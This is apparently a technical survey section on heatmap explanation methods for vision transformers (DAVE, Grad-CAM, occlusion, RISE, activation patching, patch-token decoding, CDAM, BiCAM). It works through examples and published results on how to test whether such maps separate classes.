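*DAVE* starts from the observation that most layers of a ViT multiply their input $X$ by something that itself depends on $X$, such as a table of attention weights. If $L(X)$ is that input-dependent multiplication, the layer computes $L(X)X$ plus a constant, and its derivative has two parts:

$$D_X F = \underbrace{L(X)}_{\text{transformation applied}} + \underbrace{\big(D_X L(X)(\cdot)\big)X}_{\text{change of that transformation}}.$$

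The second part can cause trouble even when a layer barely changes its input. For example, suppose a layer multiplies a single number $x$ by $1 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. The output is always within 1% of $x$, but the derivative contains the term $10x\cos(1000x)$, which swings between about −10 and 10 when $x$ is near 1. A gradient map would mainly show this swing.

DAVE keeps only $L(X)$. In practice, it blocks the gradient through the same quantities that LibraGrad holds constant, so on a standard ViT its first step is the same calculation as LibraGrad's version of input × gradient. The small gain on ViT-B reported above suggests that much of any larger advantage for DAVE must come from its later steps.

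The next step deals with the grid. DAVE moves the picture by a random transformation $\tau$, adds noise, computes the gradient with the blocked paths, and moves the result back. It repeats this 50 times, averages, and multiplies the average by the original picture:

$$\mathrm{DAVE}(X) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\epsilon}\Big[\tau^{-1}\big(W_L(\tau(X+\epsilon))\big)\Big] \odot X,$$

where $W_L$ is the combined transformation of all the layers. The patch grid stays fixed to the frame while the cat moves. Once the maps are back in position, the cat's ears line up across the 50 samples and the patch borders do not, so the borders fade.

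*DAVE* proves that averaging over Gaussian noise amounts to a convolution in the space of all possible images, not across neighbouring pixels, so it differs from blurring the finished map. A sharp detail survives if the model's response to it is stable. The theory also guarantees that averaging over movements preserves any part of the map that moves exactly with the picture and does not amplify the rest.

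This doesn't guarantee that the part that remains is the model's evidence. A ViT may respond to where an edge falls relative to its patches, and *DAVE* acknowledges that the grid-like components contribute to the model's behaviour. Removing them makes the map clearer but less complete as a description of the model. Because the gradient is blocked, as in HiLRP, the map also can't show why the model attended to a patch.

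The changes to the picture are also larger than "small rotations and noise" suggests. They include rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to a tenth of the image, and a mirror flip half of the time. For ordinary ViTs the noisy picture is

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + \sqrt{1-(1-t)^2}\;\epsilon, \qquad t \in [0, 0.5].$$

At $t = 0.5$, with pixels scaled to unit variance, the noise has three times the variance of what remains of the photograph. The average then reflects the model's behavior on degraded pictures, some of which it might classify differently. If the noise destroys fine texture that determined the original prediction, that texture could be missing from the map.

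The last multiplication adds detail directly from the photograph. Even if the averaged transformation were uniform over the cat, the product would show the cat's stripes because the pixel values differ there. A sharp contour in a DAVE map can therefore come from the model, the photograph or both.

DAVE did well in the grid tests on most of the models it covered, but it supports its separate steps only with example pictures of each stage, without scores. An evaluator can also score the map with each step switched off, view the averaged transformation before the last multiplication, and apply the same averaging to a model with random weights. If the random model's map also shows a neatly outlined cat, the neat outline comes from the procedure rather than from anything the model learned.

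### Grad-CAM on a ViT

Grad-CAM works on the output of a chosen layer instead of the pixels. In a ViT, that output is a set of patch tokens $z_i$, each with 768 numbers, or channels. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of each channel over all $N$ patches, uses the averages as weights, and keeps the positive part of the weighted sum:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial z_{ik}}, \qquad M_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k z_{ik}\Big).$$

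On a convolutional network, the usual choice is the last convolutional layer. Choosing the last layer fails on the original ViT, because the classifier reads only the class token. As Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli explain in *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), the patch tokens that leave the last layer receive no gradient, so every $\alpha_k$ is zero and the map is blank. The evaluator has to go back one layer, to the tokens that the class token still attends to. Models that average their final patch tokens before classifying don't have this problem. Neither does DINOv2, a ViT trained without labels, whose standard classifier reads both the class token and that average.

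Grad-CAM averages the gradient over patches, which assumes that a channel matters equally wherever it occurs. This holds when the classifier averages the patch tokens, but it can fail when a class token attends to some patches more than others. Suppose a single channel has the value 1 at the cat and 2 at the dog, and the class token gives the two patches weights of 0.6 and 0.2. The cat then contributes 0.6 and the dog 0.4. Grad-CAM replaces both weights with their average, 0.4, and obtains 0.4 for the cat and 0.8 for the dog. Its heatmap is therefore brightest at the dog instead of the cat, even though the gradient was computed for the correct class.

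Bilinear interpolation then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. It places each value at the centre of its cell, so between adjacent cells with values 1 and 0, the enlarged map falls from 1 to 0 over 16 pixels in ViT-Base, or 32 in the 7 by 7 grid of Swin's last stage. A threshold of 0.5 puts the outline on the border between the two cells, regardless of where the cat's edge is.

### Hiding parts of the picture

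Masking methods need no gradients or access to the model's layers. Occlusion covers one square of the image at a time, usually in grey, and records how far the class score falls. Covering each patch separately on ViT-Base takes 196 forward passes, plus one for the intact image.

Covering one patch at a time misses evidence that occurs twice. If either of the cat's ears is enough for a "tiger cat" score of 8, hiding just one ear leaves the score at 8, so both ears appear irrelevant. The reverse test, which shows one patch on a blank picture, misses features that raise the score only when they appear together, such as an ear and a whisker.

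RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation, hides many regions at once. It draws $n$ random masks $m_k$, runs the model on each masked picture, and gives every pixel the average score of the pictures in which it was visible:

$$R_p = \frac{1}{n\,q}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f_c(x \odot m_k)\, m_{k,p},$$

where $q$ is the chance that a pixel is visible. Some masks hide both ears, so RISE can detect the shared evidence. It needs one forward pass for each mask, and too few masks leave random blotches. The masks also usually consist of large soft-edged cells, which limits how closely the map can follow an outline.

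All these methods replace the hidden region with something artificial, such as a grey square, and the model may react to the replacement itself. A ViT can avoid this because it processes a list of tokens and can run on a shorter one. Transformer Input Sampling, a method from 2023, removes the tokens of hidden patches instead of painting over them. In *ViT-CX*, Xie, Li and colleagues also adapt masking to the architecture, building their maps from the patch embeddings and those embeddings' causal effect on the output rather than from the attention they receive. Dropping tokens avoids the grey squares, but a classifier trained on complete images may still respond oddly to incomplete ones.

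### Activation patching

In activation patching, an experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies selected internal values from one run into the other, and records how the output changes. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) turns this procedure into a heatmap method called CAAP.

CAAP runs the classifier on the photograph and on a plain white image, and stores all the tokens from both runs. To score the patch over the cat's ear, it replaces the white image's tokens at the ear's position with those from the photograph. It does this in the first two-thirds of the layers (layers 1 to 8 in a 12-layer model), then lets the replaced tokens and the class token continue to the output. The resulting probability of "tiger cat" is the ear's score. Repeating this for every patch gives the map.

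The score measures whether the ear's tokens alone are enough to suggest a cat, not how much the prediction would drop without the ear. These tokens already contain information from neighbouring patches in the photograph, which an ear pasted onto a white picture would lack. Izadi and colleagues regard this as an advantage up to a point. In CLIP-L/14, a model trained to match pictures with captions, attention between patches of the same object rose in the early layers and peaked near the middle, after which the patches drew more on the background. Stopping at two-thirds of the depth is meant to keep the information shared within the object and avoid most of what comes from the background. Still, a carpet patch that has absorbed information about the cat will receive credit for it.

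A single patch often carried too little signal, so the standard version copies a 3 by 3 block of patches around the one it scores. Leaving out this padding gave the worst results in the comparison. However, with padding, a background patch next to the cat has cat tokens in its block and can score highly, which may widen the cat in the heatmap by about one patch, or 16 pixels.

CAAP had the lowest area under the deletion curve of the 11 methods on all four large ViTs in the main test. Izadi and colleagues concede that the mixture of photograph and white-image tokens is unlike anything the model normally processes. The score is also a probability, which has the same drawback here as in TokenTM.

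CAAP needs as many passes through the model as occlusion when it is run one patch at a time. Izadi and colleagues reduce this number by giving each patch its own copy of the class token and running all 196 copies through the model together. Each copy attends to a different mixture of stored tokens. They report that this produces the same map as running the patches separately.

| Method | Runs of the model for one ViT-Base map | Smallest unit in the map |
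|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient, with or without LibraGrad | 1 forward, 1 backward | Pixel |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | Pixel |
| DAVE | 50 forward, 50 backward | Pixel |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward | Cell of the chosen layer |
| Occlusion, one patch at a time | 197 forward | Patch |
| RISE | 1 forward per mask | Depends on the masks |
| CAAP | 1 forward on the photograph, 1 with 196 class tokens; the white image's run is reusable | Patch, scored from a 3 by 3 block |

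Attribution patching approximates these interventions with less compute by multiplying the difference between the two runs' internal values by a gradient. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports that it takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the interventions together. The approximation assumes that the output changes linearly between the two runs, which can be badly wrong. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared it with real patching in models that control robots, and for one of them, π0.5, the correlation was 0.09, indistinguishable from zero. Anyone using the approximation on a new ViT should first check it against the real intervention on a sample of patches.

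### Applying the classifier to each patch token

The map that needs the least compute takes one forward pass. The classifier's usual input is the class token, but each patch token is also a vector of 768 numbers, so we can feed it to the classifier instead. Each patch's score is the "tiger cat" logit of its token. Language-model researchers call the equivalent technique the logit lens.

Scoring each patch with the classifier is almost the same calculation as Grad-CAM for models that classify the average of their final patch tokens. Every patch has the same gradient in these models, so Grad-CAM computes the same weighted sum as the classifier, apart from a constant and the removal of negative values. The average of the patch scores also equals the model's logit. The scores have no such connection to the logit in the original ViT, because training never applied the classifier to a patch token.

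People nevertheless expect the cat's patches to score highest for "tiger cat". Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli tested this on PartImageNet++, which has images with object masks. For each image, they averaged the true class's score over the object's patches, $S_{\text{obj}}$, and over the background, $S_{\text{bg}}$. A patch counted as object if more than half of its pixels lay inside the mask. They then computed the share of images in which $S_{\text{obj}}$ exceeded $S_{\text{bg}}$. A model is "aligned" if the share is at least 66.7%, "inverted" if it is below 33.3%, and "unexplainable" in between. For models whose loss does not reach the last layer's patch tokens, they used the patch tokens from the layer before.

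| Model | Object patches outscore background | Regime | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | Aligned | 91.2% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | Aligned | 95.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | Unexplainable | 92.6% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with sharpness-aware minimization | 6.4% | Inverted | 92.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | Inverted | 90.6% |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% | Inverted | Not a fixed-class classifier |

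Of 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, two were unexplainable and four were inverted. DeiT-S/16 and DeiT-B/16 share a design and training recipe and differ mainly in size, yet they fall at opposite ends of the range from aligned to inverted. ViT-B/16 and DeiT-S/16 are almost equally accurate, so an accurate classifier can have a heatmap in which the cat is the darkest region.

CLIP has no list of classes, so for it and similar models, Schaffer and colleagues scored each patch by its similarity to the text "a photo of a" followed by the class name. All 41 models of this kind were inverted. One possible cause was CLIP's loss, which scores all the captions in a batch against one another. But the researchers also trained a model with a loss that scores each picture-caption pair separately, and it was inverted too, at 22.5%.

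They also ruled out an artifact of token vector length. If most logits are negative, longer vectors get lower scores, which could push the object below the background. But when they compared only the vectors' directions, DeiT-S/16 stayed at 1.3%.

The share of images is a blunt measure because a tiny lead for the object counts as much as a large one. A share near 50% can also hide two opposite patterns. DINOv2-L/14 is labeled "unexplainable" as a whole, but in its second-to-last layer, images of animals were inverted and other images were unexplainable. In its last layer, images of animals were unexplainable and other images were aligned. The measure also uses only the true class, so a share of 98% doesn't show whether the "boxer" map differs from the "tiger cat" map.

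### How the same model can produce opposite maps

To find out what determines the regime, Schaffer and colleagues trained small 12-layer ViTs on artificial 20-by-20-pixel pictures. Each picture contained an 8-by-8-pixel object at a random position in a background of pure noise. They varied how strongly the object's pixels fluctuated relative to the background's, along with other settings, across 66 configurations for classifiers and 81 for models that, like CLIP, match pictures with a second input. They trained each configuration from three random starting points.

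Classifiers tended to be aligned when the background was stronger, inverted when the object was stronger, and unexplainable when the two were about equal. The matching models were usually inverted at both extremes and aligned when the two were about equal. But in one configuration of the matching task, the three starting points led to all three regimes, even though the architecture, data and loss were the same. Chance in training can therefore be enough to reverse a map, though we can't infer from such small networks and noise pictures why DeiT-S/16 is inverted.

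Their proof uses a model simple enough to solve exactly. An image is a row of $N$ numbers, one of which is the object and the rest background noise. For each class, the evidence $e_n$ at position $n$ is proportional to how much more likely its content is under that class than under the background. The best possible classifier adds up the evidence, $v = \sum_n e_n$, and its logit for that class is $\log v$ plus a class-specific constant.

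A transformer with one attention layer can compute this. Let every token attend equally to all the others, and let the layer add $\alpha v$ to each token, where $\alpha$ is a number set by the weights. The class token starts with no evidence and ends with $\alpha v$. The classifier divides by $\alpha$ and takes the logarithm, which gives $\log v$ whatever $\alpha$ is. A patch token, however, starts with its own $e_n$ and ends with $e_n + \alpha v$, so the same classifier gives it

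$$S_n = \log\left(v + \frac{e_n}{\alpha}\right)$$

plus the class constant. Say the cat patch has evidence of 6 for "tiger cat" and the dog patch 2, so that $v = 8$. Leaving out the constant, the scores are:

| $\alpha$ | Class token | Cat patch | Dog patch | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 | 2.64 | 2.30 | Cat brighter |
| −2 | 2.08 | 1.61 | 1.95 | Dog brighter |
| 100 | 2.08 | 2.09 | 2.08 | Nearly flat |

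The predictions are identical for every picture, so any training loss that depends only on the logits is the same for every version. Schaffer and colleagues prove that the object scores higher on average for every positive $\alpha$ and lower for every $\alpha$ of −1 or less. The construction has one attention layer and a logarithm in its classifier, and it needs more channels than classes, which many real ViTs don't have. It proves that an optimal transformer can have any of the three patterns, but it doesn't show that real models invert their maps this way.

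The result applies only to some kinds of heatmap. The three versions compute the same function from picture to logit, so they have the same input gradients and respond identically to masking. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and RISE would therefore each produce the same map for all three. Patch-token decoding, by contrast, depends on how the network stores its intermediate results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) similarly warns that a model may not use the information that can be decoded from its tokens. It studied a ViT trained to count objects, using two methods: swapping tokens between pictures and training simple classifiers on the tokens.

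### Checks before reading a patch-token map

An evaluator should start with the exact trained weights, not just the architecture's name. Computing $S_{\text{obj}} - S_{\text{bg}}$ for each of a few hundred masked images takes little work. The full distribution of these differences is more useful than the share above zero, and plotting it separately for groups of classes can show a split like the one in DINOv2-L/14.

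The patch tokens must go through the same final normalization as the class token before they reach the classifier. The evaluator should also know whether training shaped the patch tokens of the chosen layer, and should compare at least two layers. In the models where Schaffer and colleagues compared the last two layers, the regime stayed the same, but the share could shift by more than ten percentage points.

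Reversing the colours of an inverted model's heatmap would make the cat bright, but the evaluator has to know where the cat is to choose the reversal. If the model inverts only some images, reversing every map would also spoil the ones that were right. Even an aligned map shows only where the classifier finds something it can read as "tiger cat". Masking those patches, or patching their tokens into a blank image, tests whether the model's own score depends on them.

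## Testing class separation by changing the class on one image

To test class separation, an evaluator uses the same model and photograph to make one map for "tiger cat" and another for "boxer", then compares them. The photograph should contain both animals, with a mask for each, and the model should have a logit for each class. The method's settings, including the layer and any random noise or random masks, also have to stay the same, because otherwise the maps can differ for reasons unrelated to the class.

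The evaluator compares the maps with each other, then with the masks of both animals. A deletion test then checks whether the regions each map highlights affect the score of the class it is meant to explain. Two controls help interpret the results. Rollout gives the same map for every class, while random noise gives different maps that contain no information.

### Logit or probability

Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on gradient methods, allow the target score to be either the logit or the softmax probability. The choice changes the map. Softmax turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities, so

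$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad \log p_c = z_c - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Differentiating the logarithm gives $\nabla p_c / p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$, and therefore

$$\nabla p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k\Big).$$

The gradient of the logit, $\nabla z_c$, involves only class $c$. The gradient of the probability subtracts the average gradient over all classes, so anything that raises every logit equally cancels out. A probability map is therefore contrastive, unlike a logit map. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) describes this as the difference between "Why P?" and "Why P, rather than Q?".

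Suppose a photograph has three patches, showing a cat, a dog and some grass, and the model has only two classes. A method such as input × gradient gives these attributions:

| Score explained | Cat patch | Dog patch | Grass patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tiger cat" logit | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| "Boxer" logit | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Difference | 1.7 | −1.6 | 0 | 0.1 |

If the totals equal the logits, the probability of "tiger cat" is 0.525. With two classes, the formula reduces to the last row multiplied by 0.525 × 0.475, so the probability map is about (0.42, −0.40, 0). The grass now has a value of zero, although it contributed 1.5 of the 3.7 in the "tiger cat" logit. The logit map is therefore needed to check whether the classifier relies on lawns, while the contrastive map is better for finding out why the model scored the cat above the dog.

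The logit is safer than the probability for testing class separation. With two classes, one probability rises exactly as much as the other falls, so the two probability maps are always opposites, even if the explanation method is useless. For example, subtracting the meaningless logit maps (1, 2, 3) for "tiger cat" and (2, 1, 3) for "boxer" from each other gives the contrastive maps (−1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), which look perfectly separated even though each highlights the wrong animal.

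Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) saw nearly this pattern in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, which repeated a 2022 study of contrastive maps. They used a convolutional network trained on 200 bird species and picked photographs in which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. The logit maps for the top two species differed mostly in intensity, while the probability maps were almost complementary.

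The contrastive maps contained useful information. The researchers kept only the regions with positive scores for the second species and blurred the rest. The second species' probability relative to the top species rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with Grad-CAM's logit map, and to 0.76 with the probability map. Eriksson and colleagues note that the larger increase with the probability map is not surprising, because the test measures probability and only that map explains it.

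The probability has another drawback when the model is confident. Taking class $c$ out of the sum gives

$$\nabla p_c = p_c(1-p_c)\Big(\nabla z_c - \sum_{s\neq c}\alpha_s\nabla z_s\Big), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_c}.$$

The factor in front is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.001 at 0.999. Rescaling a single map hides this difference, but a method that averages gradients over several inputs, such as SmoothGrad, gives most weight to the inputs on which the model is least sure. Eriksson and colleagues also found that, for confident predictions, the contrastive map looked the same as the ordinary one, probably because the many unlikely classes cancelled one another. An evaluator can contrast two classes by explaining $z_{\text{cat}} - z_{\text{boxer}}$, which has no vanishing factor.

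Most Grad-CAM maps for a ViT-B/16 trained on food photographs seemed unrelated to the picture. A version of rollout weighted by class gradients highlighted the rice for one class and the noodles for the other, but these were selected examples.

### Absolute values and clipped negatives

Nielsen and colleagues describe the original form of saliency maps as taking the absolute value of the gradient. Doing this to the contrastive map above turns (1.7, −1.6, 0) into (1.7, 1.6, 0). The "boxer" map, (−1.7, 1.6, 0), becomes the same, so the class separation is lost.

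Setting negative values to zero is less destructive. The maps become (1.7, 0, 0) and (0, 1.6, 0), which still separate the animals. But the "tiger cat" map now gives the dog and the grass the same score, even though the dog counted against "tiger cat" and the grass had no effect.

Clipping can also add evidence if it happens before the final step. Suppose one attention head gives the dog patch a contribution of 0.6 to "tiger cat" and another gives it −0.6. Averaging the two heads first gives 0, because the contributions cancel. Clipping each head's negative values to zero before averaging, as Chefer's method does, gives the patch 0.3, so the dog appears in the cat's map.

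Rescaling causes a similar problem. Many evaluations rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, then keep everything above 0.5. If a signed map originally runs from −1 to 3, the cutoff is an attribution of 1. If it runs from −3 to 1, the cutoff is −1, so the highlighted region includes patches that lower the class score. Signed maps need a colour scale centred on zero, and both maps in a pair should use the same scale.

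### Comparing the maps with each other

A common way to compare two maps is Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, which is 1 if they rank the patches in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2026) used it on 800 ImageNet photographs to compare the maps for the predicted class and the runner-up. The paper defines its class-sensitivity score as $1 - \rho/2$, which would give identical maps a score of 0.5. But rollout, which by design produces the same map for both classes, scored 0.000, so the published scores must be $(1-\rho)/2$.

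Their comparison included *Attention Guided CAM* (2024), or AG-CAM, which combines attention with class gradients, and CDAM, described below. The correlations in this table follow from the published scores for ViT-B:

| Method | Class sensitivity | Rank correlation | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.000 | 1.00 | 0.397 |
| Chefer's method | 0.027 | 0.95 | 0.309 |
| AG-CAM | 0.110 | 0.78 | 0.235 |
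| LeGrad | 0.146 | 0.71 | 0.242 |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 0.259 | 0.48 | 0.249 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.262 | 0.48 | 0.248 |
| CDAM | 0.303 | 0.39 | 0.484 |

Two maps of independent random noise have an expected correlation of zero, so noise would score 0.5 and beat every method in the table. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence of class separation on its own. For example, CDAM had the highest class sensitivity but the worst deletion score, even worse than rollout's.

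Using gradients doesn't guarantee class sensitivity either. GMAR, a version of rollout that weights the attention heads by gradients, also scored 0.000 on all four model sizes. Jo and colleagues' new method multiplies the attention tables by Grad-CAM's scores, and its class sensitivity is almost the same as Grad-CAM's, so the propagation through layers seems to add little class separation.

A high correlation is also ambiguous, because most patches are usually background. Suppose a cat and a dog cover 20 patches each and the other 156 are background, ranked the same way in both maps. In the "tiger cat" map the cat ranks highest and the dog second, and in the "boxer" map they trade places. Only 40 patches move, by 20 ranks each, so

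$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 40 \times 20^2}{196\,(196^2-1)} \approx 0.987.$$

The class-sensitivity score would be 0.006 even though each map is brightest on the correct animal. Computing the correlation only over patches inside the two masks avoids this mismatch.

Similar maps for two classes can also be correct, because the runner-up class for a photograph of a boxer is often another breed with the same broad muzzle, such as "bull mastiff". A method that moved the highlights to a wall in the background for "bull mastiff" would score better even though it explained the model less accurately. This may partly explain why Chefer's method scored so low here, since most ImageNet photographs have one main object. The class-separation test works best on images with two separate objects whose classes are unlikely to share much evidence.

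Another problem is that distance between maps also depends on brightness. The maps (6, 2) and (3, 1) are about 3.2 apart in Euclidean distance, but one is just twice the other. In *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) found a real case when they compared maps for two fixed labels on 1,000 images. With Deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, the maps for the two labels were farther apart on average than with two methods known to ignore the class. But the two maps were practically the same except when one label had a negative logit. In those cases one of the maps was entirely zero, which produced the large distances.

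### Comparing the maps with the objects and the model

Masks show whether the maps differ in the right direction. The evaluator averages the signed attribution over each animal, using averages so that the larger animal has no advantage, and calculates

$$D = \big(\bar M^{\text{cat}}_{\text{on cat}} - \bar M^{\text{cat}}_{\text{on dog}}\big) + \big(\bar M^{\text{dog}}_{\text{on dog}} - \bar M^{\text{dog}}_{\text{on cat}}\big),$$

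where the superscript is the class explained. In the three-patch example, $D = (2.0 - 0.2) + (1.8 - 0.3) = 3.3$. The two brackets should also be positive separately, because a strong result for one animal can hide a failure on the other. Maps with different ranges need a common scale first.

| What the method does | Rank correlation | $D$ | Deletion with the right map minus the wrong map |
|---|---|---|---|
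| Returns one map for every class | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns random noise | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Confuses the two animals | Varies | Negative | Negative |
| Separates them correctly | Varies | Positive | Positive |

The last column doesn't need masks. Chefer and colleagues used an early version of this test on ImageNet's validation images. They measured accuracy in a deletion test using maps for the predicted class and maps for the true class. The two maps are identical when the model classifies an image correctly, so any difference in average accuracy has to come from misclassified images.

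On those images, accuracy starts at zero. Deleting evidence for the mistaken class can correct the prediction and raise the accuracy curve, while deleting evidence for the true class should keep the curve low. A class-specific method should therefore have a smaller area under the curve when it explains the true class. Switching from the mistaken class to the true class reduced the area from 17.0 to 16.0 for Chefer's method and from 34.1 to 33.6 for Grad-CAM. LRP went from 41.94 to 41.93, and partial LRP stayed at 19.64.

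One point understates the effect on the images the model misclassified. If it misclassified a fifth of all images, for instance, the effect on those would be five points. But many of the mistakes probably involve two similar classes and a single object, so the result is weak evidence of whether a method can tell a cat from a dog beside it.

### Deleting with the wrong map

Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, tested separation more directly, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with several labelled objects. They compared label names with a text-embedding model to remove pairs that might describe the same thing, such as "notebook" and "laptop". For each photograph, they made maps for two of the classes present but recorded the logit of only one. They blurred pixels from most to least important, then in the opposite order, and scored each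 map by the area between the two logit curves. A good method should give a large area only when the map is for the class whose logit was recorded.

Their own method, CDAM, takes the tokens $T_i$ that enter the last attention layer and multiplies them by the gradient of the class logit:

$$S_{i,c} = \sum_j T_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial T_{ij}}.$$

CDAM applies input × gradient to tokens late in the network instead of to pixels. The scores keep their signs, so they can be negative on a competing object. They reflect only the computation in the last transformer block and the classifier. Smooth CDAM and Integrated CDAM apply SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients to the same tokens.

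The model was a ViT with 8-pixel patches, pretrained without labels, with a linear classifier on top. Subtracting the published difference from the right-class score gives the score of the wrong map:

| Method | Map of the right class | Map of the wrong class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth CDAM | 827 | 4 | 823 |
| CDAM | 632 | −107 | 739 |
| Integrated CDAM | 669 | −39 | 708 |
| Grad-CAM | 643 | −38 | 681 |
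| Integrated Gradients | 574 | 34 | 540 |
| Input × gradient | 439 | 6 | 433 |
| Chefer's later method, without LRP | 643 | 350 | 293 |
| Partial LRP | 348 | 345 | 3 |
| Attention map | 393 | 393 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | −4 | 7 | −11 |

Grad-CAM and Chefer's later method tie at 643 in an ordinary deletion test. Changing the class separates them, because the later method's map of the wrong object still scores more than half as high as its map of the right one. The difference between classes is near zero for both SmoothGrad, whose maps fail for either class, and the attention map, which works moderately well for both.

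CDAM's negative score for the wrong class suggests that evidence for one object often counts against the other. Signed methods also have an advantage in this test because they can rank a competing dog below the background, while a method that clips negative scores to zero can at best rank the two equally.

The deletion results also differ from what people saw in the maps. Brocki and colleagues show a photograph of a burger and a hot dog for which changing the class made no apparent difference to the input × gradient or Integrated Gradients maps, and Chefer and colleagues had described such methods as class-agnostic in practice. Yet both methods separated the classes clearly in the deletion test. Comparing two heatmaps by eye can therefore miss real separation, perhaps because the maps differ in signs and fine detail that are hard to see in a speckled image.

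A second test blurred random squares and correlated the total attribution in each square with the change in the logit. Using the right class raised CDAM's score by 14.6, compared with 9.4 for Grad-CAM and 6.6 for Chefer's later method. The attention map's measured gain was −0.2, although its true gain must be zero. Differences of a few tenths, such as the gap between CDAM and Integrated CDAM (14.8), are therefore probably sampling error.

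CDAM is weak at finding the most important pixels first. It scored 404 on this part of the deletion test, where lower is better, compared with 300 for Grad-CAM and 226 for Integrated Gradients. This agrees with its poor deletion score in Jo and colleagues' experiment. Its high overall score here comes from identifying the pixels that the model doesn't need.

CDAM can also explain a concept that has no logit in the classifier, such as "dog" in a model whose classes are all breeds. The evaluator averages the final class tokens of example images of the concept and uses the photograph's similarity to that average as the target score. The resulting map explains this similarity rather than a decision by the classifier.

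### BiCAM and its settings

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, proposed BiCAM, which keeps negative values throughout and uses more layers than CDAM. In each attention head, BiCAM measures whether what the class token takes from a patch pushes the class logit up or down:

$$M_i = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \alpha^{(l)}_{h,i}\,\big(v^{(l)}_{h,i}\cdot w^{(l)}_{c,h}\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the class token's attention to patch $i$, $v$ is the patch's value vector, and $w$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to what the head delivers to the class token. The sum covers the last two-thirds of the layers, or layers 5 to 12 in ViT-B.

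Before computing the map, BiCAM softens the attention weights by dividing the comparison scores by a temperature of 2. This is the same as taking the square root of each weight and rescaling. For example, weights of 0.2 on the class token, 0.6 on the cat and 0.2 on the dog become about 0.27, 0.46 and 0.27. If the products of value and gradient are 2 for the cat and −3 for the dog, their contributions change from 1.2 and −0.6 to 0.93 and −0.80. The model still uses the original weights, so the map describes a slightly different calculation from the model's. AG-CAM also reduces attention peaks to make its maps cover more of the object.

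Su and Luo tested how well the maps match annotated objects. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, kept everything above 0.5, and computed intersection over union (IoU), the overlap with the annotation divided by the area that the two cover together:

| Method | ImageNet | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.360 | 0.069 | 0.133 |
| Chefer's method | 0.203 | 0.168 | 0.116 |
| AG-CAM | 0.521 | 0.356 | 0.281 |
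| BiCAM | 0.542 | 0.370 | 0.297 |
| BiCAM's negative part, against the other objects | – | 0.259 | 0.114 |

BiCAM's lead on ImageNet means little. It found 93% of the annotated area, but only 59% of what it marked was correct. Together with its pixel accuracy, these figures imply that it marked about 82% of the image. Marking the whole image would have scored about 0.52. On VOC, where the annotations cover less than a fifth of the image, BiCAM's 0.370 is much better than the score for marking everything.

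In a deletion test like the one for CDAM, but using only the right class, BiCAM scored 0.382 on ImageNet, compared with 0.369 for AG-CAM and 0.269 for rollout. On VOC photographs with two classes, the scores were 0.463, 0.427 and 0.148. Su and Luo didn't repeat the test with the wrong class. Their direct evidence for separation is a set of example pictures, such as an elephant and a zebra whose colours reverse when the queried class changes, and the modest overlap between negative regions and competing objects. A negative value means only that a tiny increase in that direction would lower the logit, so removing the zebra might not raise the elephant's score.

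The localization results depend heavily on two settings. These are the scores on VOC:

| Setting | IoU | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Last 8 layers, temperature 2 (standard) | 0.370 | 0.463 |
| All 12 layers | 0.284 | 0.475 |
| Last 4 layers | 0.209 | 0.457 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.105 | 0.447 |
| Temperature 3 | 0.206 | 0.490 |

Every alternative setting reduces overlap with the object by far more than 0.014, BiCAM's lead over AG-CAM. The deletion score barely changes, and it is higher with all the layers or with a temperature of 3. The standard settings therefore favour overlap with the object over agreement with the model. Su and Luo chose these settings on VOC, one of the datasets they report results on. An evaluator should choose them again on separate images before using BiCAM with another model.

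They also used the ratio of positive to negative attribution to detect adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image meant to fool the classifier. Three attacks raised the ratio, and the change in it separated attacked from clean images with an average AUROC of 0.80 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). However, measuring that change requires the clean original, which a detector in use wouldn't have.

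### Why rollout's score falls on VOC

Rollout's IoU drops from 0.36 on ImageNet to 0.07 on VOC. Missing class separation could explain some of the drop, since VOC photographs often contain several objects and rollout can't select one. Smaller objects and the fixed threshold would also lower the score, so the drop doesn't measure class separation alone.

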